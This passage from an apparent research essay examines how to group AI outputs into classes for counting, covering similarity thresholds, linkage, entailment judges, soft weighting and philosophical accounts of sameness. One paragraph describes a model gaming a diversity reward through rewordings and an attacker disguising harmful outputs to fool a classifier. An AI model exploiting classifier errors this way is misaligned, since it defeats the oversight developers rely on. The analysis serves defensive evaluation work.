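Under the written criteria, explanations with different first events count as different mechanisms, so the correct figure in the first column is 100%. Word overlap and embeddings failed because the rest of the chain stayed the same, which kept the overall similarity high. The correct figure in the second column is less clear, because two explanations with the same first event count as different only if they take a "genuinely different" route from it to the finding.

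All three versions used the same model as the judge and changed only its instructions. Without criteria, it apparently used a looser idea of a mechanism than the researchers intended. Swapping the order of the two explanations changed 5.6% of its decisions on the edited pairs, while repeating a question in the same order changed none. The edited pairs came from only four company projects, and no biologists checked them, so the exact percentages may not apply to other subjects. Overall similarity is probably a weak test in other subjects too, because changing a payment's recipient also changes only one part of a long text.

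### Chains of similar outputs

Output A can be close to B, and B to C, while A is far from C, so closeness is not an equivalence relation. Any method that uses closeness to sort outputs into classes has to separate some outputs that are close or group some that differ widely.

Suppose ten outputs have embeddings that fan out in steps of 20 degrees. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and outputs two steps apart have a similarity of 0.77. The first and last point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Real texts rarely spread so evenly or so far, but the example shows how much depends on the threshold and on the linkage, which is the rule for joining groups:

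| Linkage | Classes at 0.95 | Classes at 0.90 | Classes at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join any outputs connected by a chain of close pairs | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Join groups while their average similarity passes | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Join groups while every pair passes | 10 | 5 | 5 |

(When several merges tie, the table assumes that merging starts from one end of the fan.) A developer could report any number of classes from one to ten for the same outputs. Every threshold gives an equivalence relation only if, for any three outputs A, B and C, the similarity of A and C is at least the smaller of the similarities of A and B and of B and C. Few similarity measures meet this condition.

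Joining by chains, also known as single linkage, tends to produce what *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) calls "stringy" clusters. Wang and colleagues used it for their template families and flagged 15 of the 4,588 for possible chaining, including the largest, which has 146 members. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instead uses average similarity to group the considerations on which a model's forecasts depend. With 25 considerations in each set, the number of groups per basketball game ranged from 2 to 36.

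Two-way entailment should avoid the problem, because if A and B imply each other, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. But a model that judges entailment makes mistakes, and its instructions may loosen the standard. *VISTA* (2026), for example, has its judge ignore differences in detail, then puts two answers in the same class if a chain of matches connects them. Suppose there are two classes with five answers each, and the judge wrongly matches 2% of pairs from different classes. There are 25 such pairs, so if the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one error merges the classes.

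Comparing each answer with only one member of each class gives fewer chances for a false link, but it makes the result depend on the order of the answers. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses the first member of each class. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, this method gives one class when B comes first and two when A does. Zhang and colleagues compare each new answer with a random member of each class and put it in the first class that matches, so their count can change with both the order of the answers and the random choice of members.

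Soft weighting avoids a fixed cut-off. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes how to prepare web pages for training language models, criticizes the usual practice of deleting pages above a fixed similarity such as 0.95. It uses weighted voting for similarities between 0.90 and 1, which saves useful technical documents that a fixed threshold would remove. A simpler scheme gives each of two outputs with similarity s a weight of 1/(1 + s), so that together they count as 2/(1 + s) outputs. If their similarity rises from 0.949 to 0.951, a threshold of 0.95 cuts the count from two to one, while the weighted count falls only from 1.026 to 1.025.

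But weights cannot correct a misleading similarity score. If two payments differ only in the recipient and have a similarity of 0.99, they count as 1.005 payments, so the second adds almost nothing to the count. Weights also don't produce a list of classes, which developers need to assign each fault to someone to fix.

### Splitting too finely and merging too coarsely

Grouping outputs into classes too finely inflates counts, and grouping them too coarsely hides rare harmful outputs. Suppose a company's AI assistant makes 1,000 payments in a month, each with its own reference number. Of these, 999 go to the company's 40 suppliers and one goes to a thief who altered an invoice. Grouping the payments by identical text gives 1,000 classes, which is too many for an auditor to read. Grouping them by template gives one class, and an auditor who opens one payment at random has a 0.1% chance of finding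 the theft. Grouping them by recipient gives 41 classes, one of which contains only the stolen payment.

Whether it is worse to merge different outputs or to separate equivalent ones depends on the consequences. If reviewing one more class costs $5 and missing a theft costs $50,000, two groups of payments are worth keeping apart whenever the chance that merging them would hide a theft is above 0.01%. A team reporting how many kinds of attack it has found should instead merge groups when in doubt, because its more likely mistake is to count one attack many times.

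Developers can make merging less dangerous by requiring an exact match on the parts that could do harm, such as the recipient, the amount or the file to delete, and comparing the rest loosely. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting made-up answers about images, similarly does not merge answers that contradict each other. The step-by-step instructions from Byun and colleagues also provide a similar safeguard by making the judge consider the first event separately. Developers can also choose which member of a class to keep. The sharpest copy is a sensible choice for training videos, but a safety team should keep the most dangerous member.

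An optimizer makes both errors more common because it favors outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier mistakes a rewording for a new answer only 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that tries 50 rewordings has a 92% chance of finding at least one that earns a diversity reward, and training then makes that kind of rewording more frequent. An attacker can use the opposite error to disguise a harmful output as a copy of a harmless one. Embeddings missed 92% of the first steps that Byun and colleagues changed, which suggests that this could be easy. A classifier's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on outputs optimized to exploit its errors. Developers can test for this by having people, or a second classifier not used in training, check a sample of the classes that appear during training.

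### Whether one partition can serve every purpose

The usual argument that no single partition of outputs suits every purpose has three premises. First, a partition counts any two outputs as either the same or different. Second, some outputs differ in a way that matters for one purpose but not for another. Third, a partition suits a purpose only if it counts two outputs as different exactly when their differences matter for that purpose.

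The first premise is true by definition. It doesn't apply to soft weights, which allow degrees of sameness, but soft weights need a measure of similarity, and people with different purposes would want different measures.

There is good evidence that whether two outputs should count as the same depends on the purpose. Tan and colleagues asked models to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Some answers had the American guitarist Pat Metheny representing the United States, and others had him representing France. The judge put all of these answers in one class, which is right for measuring how many musicians a model suggests but not for checking whether its suggestions make sense. *HEDGE* makes this dependence automatic by choosing the similarity threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, so a team with a different goal would get a different threshold.

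The third premise is the weakest, because not every purpose requires merging. An investigator who keeps a log only needs to preserve differences that might matter later, and can merge entries afterward. A reference penalty can also work when only identical texts count as the same, as long as near-duplicates share the original's probability and earn equal rewards. Methods that count outputs, such as entropy bonuses, novelty bonuses and totals of distinct failures, do need merging, so the argument holds only for them. A developer can store every output in full, along with the situation in which the system produced it, and merge outputs only when a particular count requires it.

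Philosophers have proposed standards that might replace this variety with a single rule. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome held that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, staying home to visiting Rome, and climbing mountains to staying home, so his preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is climbing but not when the alternative is Rome, so staying home is two different outcomes. Under Broome's rule, he is right only if that difference makes it rational to prefer one way of staying home to the other. Without such a limit, anyone could explain away any inconsistency in their preferences by splitting one outcome into two.

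If only the user's preferences matter, the rule treats the twenty commands that delete the same file as the same, because she has no reason to prefer one to another. But a technician who studies the command history may have a reason. If anyone's good reason is enough to make two commands different, hardly any two will be the same, and counts will be inflated again. Otherwise, somebody has to choose whose reasons matter, and that choice depends on what the count is for.

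*Action individuation* (Maher, 2011) instead distinguishes actions by what entitles a person to perform them and what they then permit or require. In baseball, a batter who hits a pitch may run to first base, and the other team should try to get him out. A fan who ran onto the field and hit the same pitch with the same swing would not have made a hit, because it was not his turn to bat. Maher's claim is about particular actions that people have performed, but it extends naturally to classes of possible actions. Deleting a file with the user's permission and deleting it without permission would then be different actions, because only the second calls for an apology and an attempt to recover the file.

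Maher's theory picks out a difference that many safety teams care about, but it does not specify how to work out an action's role. It therefore leaves open whether hitting the pitch and hitting the ball are the same action. People subject to different rules may also assign different roles to the same deletion.

Ordinary judgment doesn't supply a single rule either. In Ulatowski's experiments, the morality of the outcomes affected how people distinguished actions. This doesn't prove that people were right to distinguish them that way, and a defender of one partition could call it a bias. But if people also separate harmful outputs more or less readily than harmless ones, a classifier trained on human labels of harmless chat may draw the wrong boundaries among attacks.

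### The case for counting effects

For systems that act on computers, effect on the world seems the best single criterion. Harm is an effect, so grouping outputs by effect separates those that do different amounts of harm. A system also gains nothing by rewording a command if the result is the same. Developers can test for sameness directly by running each of the twenty delete commands on a copy of the computer and hashing the files that remain. This takes 20 runs instead of 190 comparisons between pairs. Having exactly the same result is an equivalence relation, so a chain of matches can't link outputs with different results.

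One objection is that the twenty commands have the same effect only if the developer ignores the command history, and the choice of what to ignore again depends on purposes. That choice may still be easier to defend than a similarity threshold, because a developer can publish a list of what the test ignored and others can dispute each item.

Two commands can also have the same effect by coincidence. If a folder contains only one file, deleting that file has the same result as deleting everything in the folder, but the second command could destroy far more in another folder. Running each command from many starting states reveals most such cases, though it takes more computation. This works less well for advice and persuasion, because the effect depends on who reads the text, and developers can't return a reader to their earlier state to test another output.

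Permission is harder to accommodate, because the same files remain whether or not the user agreed to the deletion. A defender of the criterion can add the user's consent to the description of the world, but consent was there before the command ran, so it isn't one of the command's effects. The criterion would then depend on both effects and entitlements, which is closer to Maher's view.

Finally, counting outputs by their effects can hide faults that need separate repairs. An assistant might delete the same file because it misread the word "old" or because it ignored a permission setting. Counting by effect would treat these as one problem, and a developer who fixed only the misreading would see the same deletion happen again.
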